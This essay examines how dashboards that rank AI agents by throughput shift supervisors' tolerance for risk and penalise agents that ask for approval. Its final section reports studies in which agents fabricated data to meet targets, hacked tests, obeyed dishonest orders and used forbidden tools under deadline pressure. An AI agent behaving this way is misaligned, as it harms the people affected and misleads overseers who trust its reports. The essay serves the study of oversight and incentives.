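# Performance dashboards that rank AI agents, and how they affect the people who supervise them

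## Who supervises AI agents and what tolerance for risk means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or issuing refunds. An organization that runs several agents can compare them on a performance dashboard, which may rank the agents, or the people who run them, by some measure of output. Suppose a customer support manager sees on such a ranking that Agent A closed 900 tickets last week and Agent B closed 600. Both agents currently ask a person before issuing a refund. The manager has to decide whether Agent A may issue refunds without asking.

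Companies can already buy most of what this manager is using. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, announced new customer service agents whose tasks include processing refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). The payments company Stripe offers the manager's choice as a setting. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains that, by default, a refund started by an AI agent goes on hold until a human reviewer approves it. An administrator can limit that rule to refunds above a chosen amount, or delete it. Digital Today reported that Suja Viswesan, an IBM security executive, described a customer service agent that approved refunds on its own, against the company's policy.

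The manager can see from the count of closed tickets how much work each agent gets through, but not how often either agent would pay the wrong person. The question is whether seeing the ranking makes her more willing to allow risky actions, meaning actions with a meaningful chance of serious, unauthorized or irreversible harm. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, by showing supervisors a ranking of AI agents and recording what they then approve, so most of the evidence comes from other workplaces and from experiments on related questions.

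### Three decisions a supervisor makes

Operators are the people or teams that set agents to work and answer for their output. A supervisor is anyone who manages operators or who can approve, stop or restrict an agent's actions. The same person is often both operator and supervisor. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that the user of an agent pursues their own goal with it while also having to judge whether each step is safe. A ranking of operators therefore directly affects many of the people who decide what agents may do.

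The smallest decision is whether to approve a single action. For example, Agent A asks to refund $80 to a named customer, and the manager approves or refuses. She can judge only the details that the request includes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail inside one of its steps.

Setting an agent's standing permissions is a larger decision because it covers actions that nobody has seen yet. The manager in the example faces this decision. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) classes it as "steering", which means setting the agent's limits before it starts, as opposed to watching it work or checking the results afterwards. Loosening those limits over time can be sensible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that humans cannot approve every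 step in a long chain of actions, and proposes relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability. By that standard, the manager would want a record of the refunds Agent A has requested and how many were correct, but she only has a record of its speed.

She may also have to choose which agents or operators to keep, promote or buy. If she replaces Agent B with a second copy of Agent A, she takes on all of Agent A's behavior, including how readily it escalates (pauses to pass a decision to a human). When making these choices, she works from totals and sees few or no individual requests. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a related distinction between real-time oversight of single outputs and systemic oversight, which often relies on data gathered over days or weeks. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual AI reports,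 while clinical safety officers use dashboards that summarize trends. Rankings are best suited to systemic oversight, so they may well influence purchases and permissions more than any single approval.

### An illustrative model of the approval threshold

A small model helps to show what a ranking might change. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. A supervisor approves an action when

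b + r > p × k × L

where b is the value of the task, r is the value to the supervisor of rising in the ranking, p is the probability of harm, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and k is the share of that loss that the supervisor bears. Dividing both sides by k × L gives the approval threshold, the highest probability of harm at which the supervisor still lets the action go ahead:

approval threshold = (b + r) / (k × L)

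Tolerance for risk means how high this threshold is.

If a task is worth 10 and the possible loss is 10,000, in any currency, the threshold is 10 / 10,000, or 0.1%, when there is no ranking (r = 0) and the supervisor bears the whole loss (k = 1). If a ranking makes one more closed ticket worth an extra 10 to the supervisor, the threshold doubles to 0.2%. If the supervisor also bears only half of the loss, it doubles again, to 0.4%.

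A request with a 0.3% chance of harm falls into the gap. The organization gains 10 from the task but loses 30 on average from possible harm, so it would want the supervisor to refuse. The supervisor gains 20, counting the ranking, and loses 15 on average, so she approves. She judges the danger correctly, but her incentives differ from her employer's.

The outcome then depends on r and k, either of which could be small or large. If the support manager runs both agents and nobody compares her with other managers, she gains nothing when Agent A beats Agent B, so r is zero. It becomes positive once her pay or standing depends on how her agents rank. Experiments on ranked people can show whether people care about rank when no pay is attached to it.

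As for k, a supervisor can escape part of a loss because others share the responsibility. Gaube and colleagues examined the case of a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them. Delay may have a similar effect, because the person who approved an agent's actions may have moved to another job by the time anyone adds up the errors. Noe Ramos, an executive at the software company Agiloft, said that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale, with small errors accumulating over time, according to Digital Today.

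Blame can also have the opposite effect. Passi and Singh warn that people who oversee agents risk becoming "moral crumple zones", who absorb responsibility for failures that others shaped. In the model, this raises k and lowers the threshold, which makes the supervisor stricter but no better at seeing which requests are dangerous.

Thresholds depend on the stakes, so a higher threshold is evidence of greater tolerance for risk only when the actions being compared are alike. For example, if the manager lets Agent A issue refunds of up to $20 without asking, the cap makes L small, and everyone, including her employer, can accept a much higher probability of error.

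### Telling tolerance from poor detection

In the model, the supervisor knows p. Real supervisors have to estimate it from what is on the screen, so they can also let a dangerous action through because they failed to recognize it. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two failures by distinguishing how well a person can tell danger from safety and how much suspicion that person needs before acting. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, but list "tolerance for risks" separately, as part of an overseer's willingness to intervene.

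Suppose that every request is either dangerous or safe, and that the supervisor either blocks it or approves it. Call the share of dangerous actions she blocks H (for hits), and the share of safe actions she blocks F (for false alarms). The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. The two measures, in the form that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives for people checking AI-assisted work, are

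d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The sensitivity d′ ("d prime") measures how far apart dangerous and safe requests look to the supervisor, and it is 0 if she cannot tell them apart at all. The criterion c measures how much evidence of danger she needs before she blocks a request. When c is 0, she approves dangerous requests at the same rate as she blocks safe ones, and a higher c means she is more inclined to approve.

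| Supervisor | Dangerous actions blocked | Safe actions blocked | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Greater tolerance | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Poorer detection | 65% | 21% | 1.2 | 0.2 |

At the starting point, the supervisor lets through 20% of dangerous actions. Greater tolerance for risk raises that to 40% and poorer detection raises it to 35%, so an organization that only counted incidents could hardly tell the two apart. It could distinguish them by also counting the safe requests she blocks. Out of a thousand safe requests, she blocks 100 at the starting point, 30 when she is more tolerant, and 210 when her detection is worse. The remedies also differ, because a more tolerant supervisor can still spot danger as well as before, and better information will do little for her unless her incentives change. If her detection has worsened, she needs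 clearer requests or more time to read them.

According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best criterion for a given set of payoffs depends on the odds that a request is safe, multiplied by what is at stake in a safe request and divided by what is at stake in a dangerous one. (Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, c is the natural logarithm of this ratio divided by d′.) A ranking increases the numerator, since the supervisor now loses r as well as b when she blocks a safe action. Raising the approval threshold from 0.1% to 0.4%, as in the earlier example, roughly quadruples the ratio, which adds about 0.65 to c for a supervisor with a d′ of 2.1. She would go from blocking 80% of dangerous actions and 10% of safe ones to blocking about 57% and 3%, close to the second row of the table.

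The same ratio also rises when the supervisor comes to believe that dangerous requests are rare, even if her payoffs have not changed. A rise in c therefore counts as greater tolerance only if her beliefs about how common danger is have held steady. The support manager, for example, might take Agent A's place at the top of the ranking as a general sign of quality, lower her estimate of p, and approve more requests while her threshold stays at exactly 0.1%. This is plausible, because *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found in controlled simulations that participants who believed more strongly that an AI would be correct were substantially more likely to hand decisions to it. But that finding concerns belief in accuracy, and it remains to be shown that a high place in a speed ranking produces such a belief.

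There is already good evidence that people overseeing AI agents are poor at detecting defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose code contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. People who feel equally sure whether or not they have missed something have a problem of sensitivity rather than a willingness to take risks.

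Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval requests, can change both measures. A supervisor who blocks 5% of requests at random and approves the rest without reading has a d′ of 0 and a c of about 1.6. Pressure for speed could plausibly shift both measures in the same direction. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs among the incentives that undermine oversight.

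Calculating H and F requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and approval logs like those coding agents generate do not show that. Seeded test actions, which are harmless requests that look dangerous and that a tester mixes in with the real ones, would provide some of this information.

### What carries over from other workplaces

Police departments, call centers, sales teams and warehouses compared people by output before they had AI agents. There, too, a human supervisor decided how much risk to allow. The main reason to expect evidence from those workplaces to be informative is that a supervisor has an interest in her own position, a share of the blame and limited attention whether she oversees people or AI agents. Vendors encourage the comparison. AWS told the trade publication CX Dive that companies can monitor its customer service agents in the same way as a human employee, with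 supervisors evaluating accuracy, compliance and customer satisfaction.

The parallel is weaker for the ranked worker. An employee may cut corners to win a promotion or avoid dismissal, but an agent has no career. A ranking affects an agent only through what people do next, such as rewriting its instructions, widening its permissions or replacing it. Findings about how employees react to their own rank therefore apply more to operators than to agents.

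Agents also work faster than the people who check them. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single geography question. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe oversight becoming overloaded faster than humans can intervene. Evidence from workplaces where people set the pace therefore probably understates how badly supervisors can miss errors when agents set it.

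A manager who promotes a careless clerk puts one careless person in a bigger job, but if she frees Agent A from approvals and runs 200 copies of it, a flaw in one is likely to be a flaw in all of them. An agent's record is also harder to extrapolate from than a person's. Reid and colleagues describe the abilities of current agents as "jagged", high in some domains and lower in others, and sensitive to small changes in how someone words a prompt. An experienced clerk who handles password resets quickly and well can probably learn to handle refunds, but the manager has much less reason to assume the same of Agent A.

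## How throughput rankings are calculated and why they penalize caution

A throughput metric measures work done per unit of time or cost. A typical example is the number of tickets an agent closes each week. To rank agents by such a metric, someone has to decide what to count, out of what total, over what period, whether to adjust for hard tickets, and how to order the results. Each decision can change an agent's rank even if its work stays the same, and several of them penalize an agent that stops to ask questions.

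### What current dashboards display

The clearest example is the "Teammates Ranking" tab in monitoring software from Edge Delta, which calls its AI agents teammates. According to Edge Delta's *AI Team Performance*, the tab lists each agent's average score, response time, share of positive user ratings, number of interactions and number of tokens used (tokens are the units of text that models process). The tab has no column for escalations, errors or blocked actions.

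Larger vendors mostly offer comparisons that a manager can read as a ranking. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests. Its *AI Agent Analytics dashboard* charts the ten agents with the highest customer satisfaction and the ten with the lowest. ServiceNow's *Value tab in AI Control Tower* describes another screen, which lists the five AI systems that generated the most value, measured in hours. AWS's *AI Agent performance dashboard*, for the call center product Amazon Connect, has a table with a row for each version of each agent.

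Some products compare AI agents with human employees. Calabrio's *Compare the performance of human and virtual agents* covers evaluation scores, customer sentiment and handle time, and Freshdesk's *AI and Human Agent Impact Analysis* covers response times, handovers and who resolved each conversation. Collibra's *AI Command Center Agents dashboard* comes closer to comparing operators, since a manager who clicks on its chart of trust scores sees each agent's score and owner together.

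Vendors intend these figures to guide decisions. Microsoft (2025) advertised Agent 365 as a way for leaders to track agents' performance, speed and quality and so "make informed deployment decisions".

Most of the products also report on safety or quality, though often on a different screen from speed. The table below also draws on Salesforce's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*, a tutorial for managers of its agents, and Microsoft's guide to managing agents in its admin center.

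| Product | Speed, volume or savings | Safety or quality | Where the safety figures are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Delta | Response time, interactions, tokens | User ratings, average score | None listed |
| ServiceNow | Tasks closed, average closing time, "efficiency gain" | Actions blocked by security controls | Separate security page |
| AWS | Number of uses, response time, conversation turns | Goal success, correct use of tools | Same table as speed |
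| Salesforce | Sessions, response time, deflection | Following instructions, toxicity of replies | Separate "Trust" tab |
| Microsoft | Hours of run time, active users | Agents with security risks or errors | Same overview, as totals |

None of the five has a table comparing agents by speed that also shows how often each agent took a harmful or unauthorized action. Microsoft's comes fairly close. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes security and compliance flags on individual agents, which administrators can reach from the same overview as the usage figures. ServiceNow also has the information somewhere, since Fortune (2026) reported that its AI Control Tower detects policy violations in real time and tracks cost and productivity.

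At Amazon, measures of speed came before measures of quality. AWS's *Amazon Connect now provides improved analytics and monitoring for AI agents* (2025) listed the number of interactions, hand-off rate, conversation turns and average handle time. Five months later, AWS's *Amazon Connect now provides eight new metrics* (2026) added measures of goal success, how accurately agents choose tools, and how faithful their replies are to the facts of the conversation. Newer products may start with both. VentureBeat reported that the dashboards in Frontier, OpenAI's agent platform, cover success rates, accuracy and response time.

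### From tickets to a ranking

Many customer service dashboards feature the deflection rate, which Salesforce's tutorial defines as the share of sessions that ended without escalation to a human or another agent. An agent can raise this rate by solving more problems or by refusing to hand them over. In the tutorial, a fictional resort manager wants to cut escalations to 50%. The escalation rate is already 42%, yet the tutorial says it needs improvement, as if fewer escalations were always better.

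In an account of its support metrics, Salesforce separates escalations that customers requested from those where the agent could not resolve the question. Neither category isolates the case that matters most here, in which the agent could issue a refund but pauses because it might be wrong. An agent that pauses for approval and then finishes the job itself may not appear in the escalation rate. The pause would still lower the touchless rate, a metric Microsoft lists for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. That rate is the share of transactions completed without human intervention.

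A metric can be designed so that it doesn't penalize escalation. Zendesk's *Understanding the AI agents dashboard in analyst copilot* defines an "understood conversations rate", which counts a conversation as a success if the agent understood the request and followed the correct workflow, even if that workflow ended in escalation. An agent that correctly passes a large refund to a human therefore doesn't lower its score.

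A person or a program also has to judge whether each task succeeded. Microsoft counts a session as resolved if the customer confirms it, or if the customer never replies and the agent's own logic infers success. ServiceNow uses AI to estimate customer satisfaction. The choice of judge can change which agent ranks first. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) found that on one public test of agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts labeled the results, while OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked first when a small OpenAI model labeled them.

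An agent's acceptance rate also depends on which pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) are counted. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. GitHub Copilot came last, with 43% of its requests accepted. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) started from the same collection but kept only closed requests that came from projects with permissive licenses and had a comment from someone other than the creator. In that sample, Copilot's acceptance rate was 68.0%, higher than the 61.6% for another agent, Devin.

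Huang reports that counting an agent as successful if any of four attempts worked raised scores on a customer service test by about 18 to 20 percentage points. Counting this way may be reasonable for drafting a reply, but if the task is sending money, the failed attempts can do damage too. Safety measures can also use counts where rates would make more sense. ServiceNow's security page lists the agents with the most blocked actions, so an agent with 10 blocks in 10,000 actions would appear above one with 5 blocks in 500.

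Amazon's dashboard covers the last week unless the manager chooses another period, from 15 minutes to three months. Speed is known at once, but errors take longer to surface. Microsoft's "first-contact resolution" requires seven days without a return contact, so a ticket that an agent closed yesterday already counts toward volume but not yet toward this measure. A mistaken refund that auditors find after four months falls outside even the longest window. Missing data can also make an agent look better than it is. Collibra's trust score includes the share of quality checks an agent passed over seven days, but *Operational trust for AI agents* explains that the score omits this component if the week has no monitoring data.

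The mix of work can reverse a ranking. Suppose Agents A and B each work 40 hours on password resets, which are quick, and billing disputes, which are slow.

| Agent | Password resets | Billing disputes | Tickets closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 850, at 2 minutes each | 50, at 14 minutes each | 900 |
| B | 400, at 1 minute each | 200, at 10 minutes each | 600 |

Agent B is faster at both kinds of ticket but ranks second because it received four times as many disputes. If each agent had received the combined mix of five resets to every dispute, A would have closed 600 tickets and B 960. Disputes are also more likely to involve refunds, so the agent with the harder work probably has more reasons to ask for approval. ServiceNow's "efficiency gain" has the same weakness. It compares the average closing times of tasks with and without AI agents, so the gain will look larger than it is if managers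 give the agents the easy tasks.

Adjusting for task difficulty sometimes changes real rankings very little. Pinna and colleagues found that projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. OpenAI's Codex beat Devin overall, by 77.9% to 61.6%, but Devin was ahead on changes to software tests, by 64.7% to 59.6%. Only six of the 64 comparisons between two agents on the same type of task were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Devin's lead was not one of them. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found Codex ahead in most task types. A clear leader may well keep its rank after adjustment, but agents with similar scores or very different workloads are more likely to change places.

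Sorting the results hides the size of the gaps between agents, even when first and second place are only one ticket apart. Colors have a similar effect. In Salesforce's tutorial, the part of the agent that answers general questions gets a green bar for deflecting 65% of sessions, and the part that books scuba diving and snorkeling gets an orange one for 32%. The low figure did reveal a real fault, an ambiguous instruction, and customers were abandoning those sessions unusually often. But an agent might be right to involve a human in a scuba booking, and the bar would be orange in that case too.

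### What it costs an agent to ask

Suppose an agent needs 4 minutes for each task. If it never asks for approval, it finishes 120 tasks in 8 hours. If it asks on every tenth task and waits 10 minutes for the answer, every ten tasks take 50 minutes instead of 40, and it finishes 96.

If a task is worth $10, the 24 missing tasks cost the organization $240 a day. The agent asks an average of 9.6 questions a day, so each question costs $25. If a mistake would cost $5,000, asking breaks even when one question in 200 prevents such a mistake, or about one every 21 working days. The manager sees only the 24 missing tasks in the ranking because it doesn't record prevented losses.

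Suppose asking would prevent a $5,000 loss every 10 working days. The agent that never asks would produce $1,200 of work a day but lose an average of $500 of it, leaving $700, compared with $960 for the agent that asks. The agent that never asks would still rank first on throughput by a wide margin. Even at the break-even rate of one loss every 21 working days, roughly four weeks in five would pass without a loss, so a weekly dashboard would usually have no loss to weigh against that agent's extra output.

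Much of the penalty comes from the supervisor's delay, but the ranking counts all of it against the agent. If she answered in 1 minute instead of 10, the cautious agent would finish about 117 tasks, and asking would cost the organization about $29 a day, not counting her time.

An agent that can start another task while it waits for a reply would close almost as many tasks as one that never asks. Throughput rankings therefore penalize caution only to the extent that waiting blocks other work. Asking would still worsen other metrics, raising the average time to close a task from 4 minutes to 5 and lowering the touchless rate from 100% to 90%.

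Some companies could estimate the missing benefit. Microsoft's list includes "audit findings avoided", but a company has to calculate that figure from its own audit records. The savings estimate is much easier to get. Microsoft's formula subtracts nothing for mistakes. By default, it credits an agent with six minutes saved each time the agent draws on a knowledge source, and it values an hour at $72, so each use adds $7.20 to the agent's estimated value.

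### How much of a ranking is chance

Take ten identical agents, each of which succeeds at 80% of tasks, and score each of them on 200 tasks. Each score has a standard error, the typical size of its chance deviation, of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

The highest and lowest of ten such scores are typically about 3.1 standard errors apart, or about 9 percentage points. The manager would see one agent at about 84% and another at about 76%, although the two are equally good. Four times as many tasks would only halve the gap. To distinguish an agent with a true success rate of 82% from one with a rate of 80%, she would need about 6,000 tasks from each by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference).

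Chance can also make looser supervision look effective. The agent in last place is there because of bad luck, so its score will rise by about 4 points on average the following week whatever anyone does. If the manager removes its approval requirements after the bad week, she will probably see an improvement and may credit her decision.

Public test results contain the same kind of noise. Huang compared the ten highest-scoring entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Only 5 of the 45 pairs had a clear winner by at least two percentage points however Huang weighted the tasks. In 39 pairs, the gap was too small or too uncertain to name a winner. No pair had a clear winner under a stricter method that accounted for making 45 comparisons at once.

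Rankings of whole fields of agents can be much more dependable than this suggests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the variation in scores on a range of agent tests reflected lasting differences. For complete agents (a model plus the software that gives it tools and instructions), reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994, where 1 means no noise.

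The two results are compatible because reliability depends on how widely agents' true success rates vary. If those rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, scores based on 200 tasks would have a reliability of about 0.93, but neighbors in the ranking would still often be in the wrong order. A manager could safely conclude that the top agent is better than the bottom one at whatever the metric measures, but not that the first is better than the second.

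Hardy and colleagues found much lower reliability, ranging from 0.148 to 0.841, when they ranked the underlying models rather than complete agents. A company that keeps a top-ranked agent's model but replaces the software around it can't assume that the rank will carry over. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1, because most of the uncertainty came from testing each model with too few kinds of surrounding software.

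The penalty for asking recurs every week, so it doesn't average out as random differences between agents do. As the manager collects more data, the shortfall of 24 tasks a day becomes clearer.

### Why unmeasured work suffers

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard theory of this problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure the results of some tasks better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's effort, a stronger reward for the better-measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. One of their examples was paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

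When the employer can measure only one of two tasks, the best strength of reward for that task is proportional to

B₁ − s × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and s is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If the result is zero or less, the employer does best to offer no reward for the measured task, provided that the worker would do some of both tasks anyway. Noise in the metric weakens the best reward further, because a worker who dislikes risk needs compensation for having pay depend on luck.

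The earlier example roughly fits this formula. Dropping 9.6 questions a day makes room for 24 more tasks, so each extra task means asking 0.4 fewer questions. A task is worth $10. If one question in 200 prevents a $5,000 loss, a question is worth $25 on average, and the net value of an extra task is $10 − 0.4 × $25 = $0. If questions prevent losses more often than that, the organization should not reward speed at all.

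Like other findings about employees, the theory applies more to operators than to agents. An operator who wants to climb a ranking of closed tickets can spend the afternoon making the agent faster or checking whether its refund limits work, but only the speed gain will show up in next week's ranking. The conflict disappears if the two kinds of work help each other. For example, if testing prevents errors that would reopen tickets, and the ranking covers a long enough period to count reopened tickets, rewarding throughput can also encourage care.

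Goodhart's law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The popular version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the same decade, in what is now called Campbell's law, that the more heavily people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor.

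Suppose a company starts judging its operators by deflection rate. Goodhart's law predicts that the rate will become a worse guide to how many problems the agents solve, for example because operators hide the option to speak to a human. Campbell's law adds that the service will get worse, since customers who need a human can no longer reach one. Neither law predicts how large the effect will be or how soon it will appear. A dashboard may stay informative for a long time if nobody's pay or standing depends on it.

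## How targets change what AI agents do

A ranking can change what an agent does even if the supervisor's approval threshold stays the same. An operator who wants an agent to rank higher can write a target into its instructions, such as "close at least 900 tickets a week", or try several versions of the agent and keep the one that scores best.

A new target for an agent may cause its supervisor to let more harm through, even if she becomes no more lenient. Take a supervisor who blocks 80% of dangerous actions. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, she lets 2 through. If a new target raises the number of dangerous requests to 30, she lets 6 through, although her tolerance for risk and her ability to spot danger haven't changed. She also can't block anything the agent does without asking, and a target for closed tickets gives the operator a reason to have the agent ask less often.

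There is some evidence that people who build agents copy whatever ranks well. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest in which teams regularly watched the top agents on a public leaderboard and adjusted their own in response. But the leaderboard changed so often that several teams decided to aim for consistency instead of occasional high scores.

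### Setting a goal instead of giving rules

People who state only the result they want can get rule-breaking without asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a standard measure of cheating in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent per point reported, so reporting a 1 as a 6 earned an extra five cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

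| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Program following rules | Specified what to report for each of the six outcomes | About 75% |
| Program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports, from honest to fully dishonest | About 50% |
| Program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

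The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people to these conditions. A second let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results were almost the same among those who did. The scoring probably exaggerates the last gap a little, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of giving a dishonest order. Participants who cheated by writing rules had to state that a 1 should become a 6, while those who turned a dial toward profit never had to spell out a lie. Similarly, a support manager who told an agent to skip identity checks would know she had asked for that. If she instead tells it to close 900 tickets a week and it skips the checks to save time, she can truthfully say she never asked it to. If her employer accepts this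 defense, she bears less of any loss, and her approval threshold rises.

The evidence is less alarming for instructions in ordinary language, which is how operators usually write them. When participants could write whatever they liked, only about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly as many as in the rules condition. But AI models carried out about 95% of fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task and about 60% in a tax-reporting task, while human agents carried out only about 25% to 40%, even though the researchers paid them to comply. A company that replaces clerks with similarly obedient agents therefore loses some people who would have refused to cheat. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all of them now old.

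### Targets that conflict with rules

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a dashboard target. It used 40 simulated workplace tasks, each with a performance indicator that the agent could improve by breaking a rule. In one task, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualified. An agent running MiniMax-M2.7 decided that the other 25 patients' lab results "might be data entry errors" and overwrote them with values that passed.

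The revised paper covers 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7 never broke the rules, while GPT-5.5 broke them in 21.2% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8% and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. Other AI models scored the runs, and no human checked the scores. When the models later judged their own runs, they recognized 61% to 96% of their violations as unethical, depending on the model. Ignorance of the rules therefore explains few of the violations, and merely repeating the rules may not prevent them.

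Each task had two versions, one with an order to achieve the result and one that only mentioned that a good result mattered. Across the 473 pairs of runs that the agents completed, they broke the rules in 34% of runs with the order and 29% without it. An operator who only mentions a target may therefore get nearly as many violations as one who insists on it. Both versions included the target, so the comparison can't show how many violations the target itself caused.

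*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to isolating that effect. Coding agents received problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass, and instructions not to tailor their code to the tests. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. Among agents with no teammates' work to look at, 4 of 68 cheated. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. The added sentence told the agents how the system would score their work, but it set no quota and promised no reward.

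### Deadlines, competition and other pressure

Deadlines may be even more powerful than targets. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation favored certified suppliers, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. In the condition with a mildly worded regulation and a small, unlikely fine, an urgent deadline cut compliance to 9% or less in every model. Two of them, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, had complied at least 84% of the time without the deadline. (For others the deadline made little difference, because they rarely complied anyway: Grok 4.1 Fast did so only 8% of the time without one.)

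The certified suppliers also took at least seven days to deliver, while the others took two or three, so a deadline directly discouraged the lawful choice. A company board policy that put cost first worked more like a performance target. It reduced compliance to between 0% and 4% in five models, regardless of the size of the fine. A supervisor who read the agents' replies could have caught most of these violations, since the agents mentioned the regulation in 96% of violations across the whole study.

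Two other experiments show that pressure affects what agents do, but give less evidence about which kind of pressure matters. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) set up tasks in which following the rules blocked the goal. In one, an agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9:00 without booking a flight, but the fastest train arrived five hours late. When pressure went from low to high, GPT-4o passed 55% of rule checks instead of 71%, but completed 69% of tasks instead of 61%. A ranking based on tasks completed would have counted that as an improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on both measures, passing 47% of checks instead of 69% and completing 59% of tasks instead of 66%.

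*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a safe tool and a forbidden one for the same job. The safe tool always returned an error, while messages applied one of six kinds of increasing pressure, including a lack of time, money or resources. Every kind made harmful choices more common, but the most effective kind varied between model families. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for choosing the forbidden tool, at 79.0%. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though the tool's description contained the same warnings.

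The evidence on competition is more limited. *LCO* (2026) simulated agents that revised their output to match the most engaging content produced by any of them, and reported that this strongly reinforced harmful side effects. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) simulated races to develop AI and found that models differed in how being ahead or behind affected their willingness to take unsafe steps, but it described these results as exploratory. Neither result supports a general rule that agents take more risks when they fall behind.

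Most of these violation rates come from tasks designed so that an honest agent would fall short of the target. Such conflicts might be rare on a real dashboard. If one ticket in 100 forced a choice between the target and a rule, and the agent broke the rule in 30% of those cases, an agent handling 900 tickets a week would break it about three times a week. How often conflicts arise depends on the target. A quota of 600 tickets creates none for an agent that can close 600 honestly, but a ranking always puts one agent last, so at least one operator has a reason to push harder however well all the agents perform.

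### Which agents a ranking keeps

A ranking can increase violations by helping rule-breaking agents win more work, even if no operator changes an agent's instructions. Köbis and colleagues also let participants choose an agent after seeing some of its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, which they had an obvious motive to choose because they kept the profits. They were also more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

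The same selection can happen when nobody wants cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) had an AI coordinator assign each programming task to one of four agents. One of the four had learned to fool the automated tests, and its cheats counted as passes in the record the coordinator saw. Several of the models that served as coordinator chose this agent more often than they chose an honest version of it under the same name, even though they were instructed to get the tasks solved correctly and cheaply. A human manager working from a similar record could make the same mistake.

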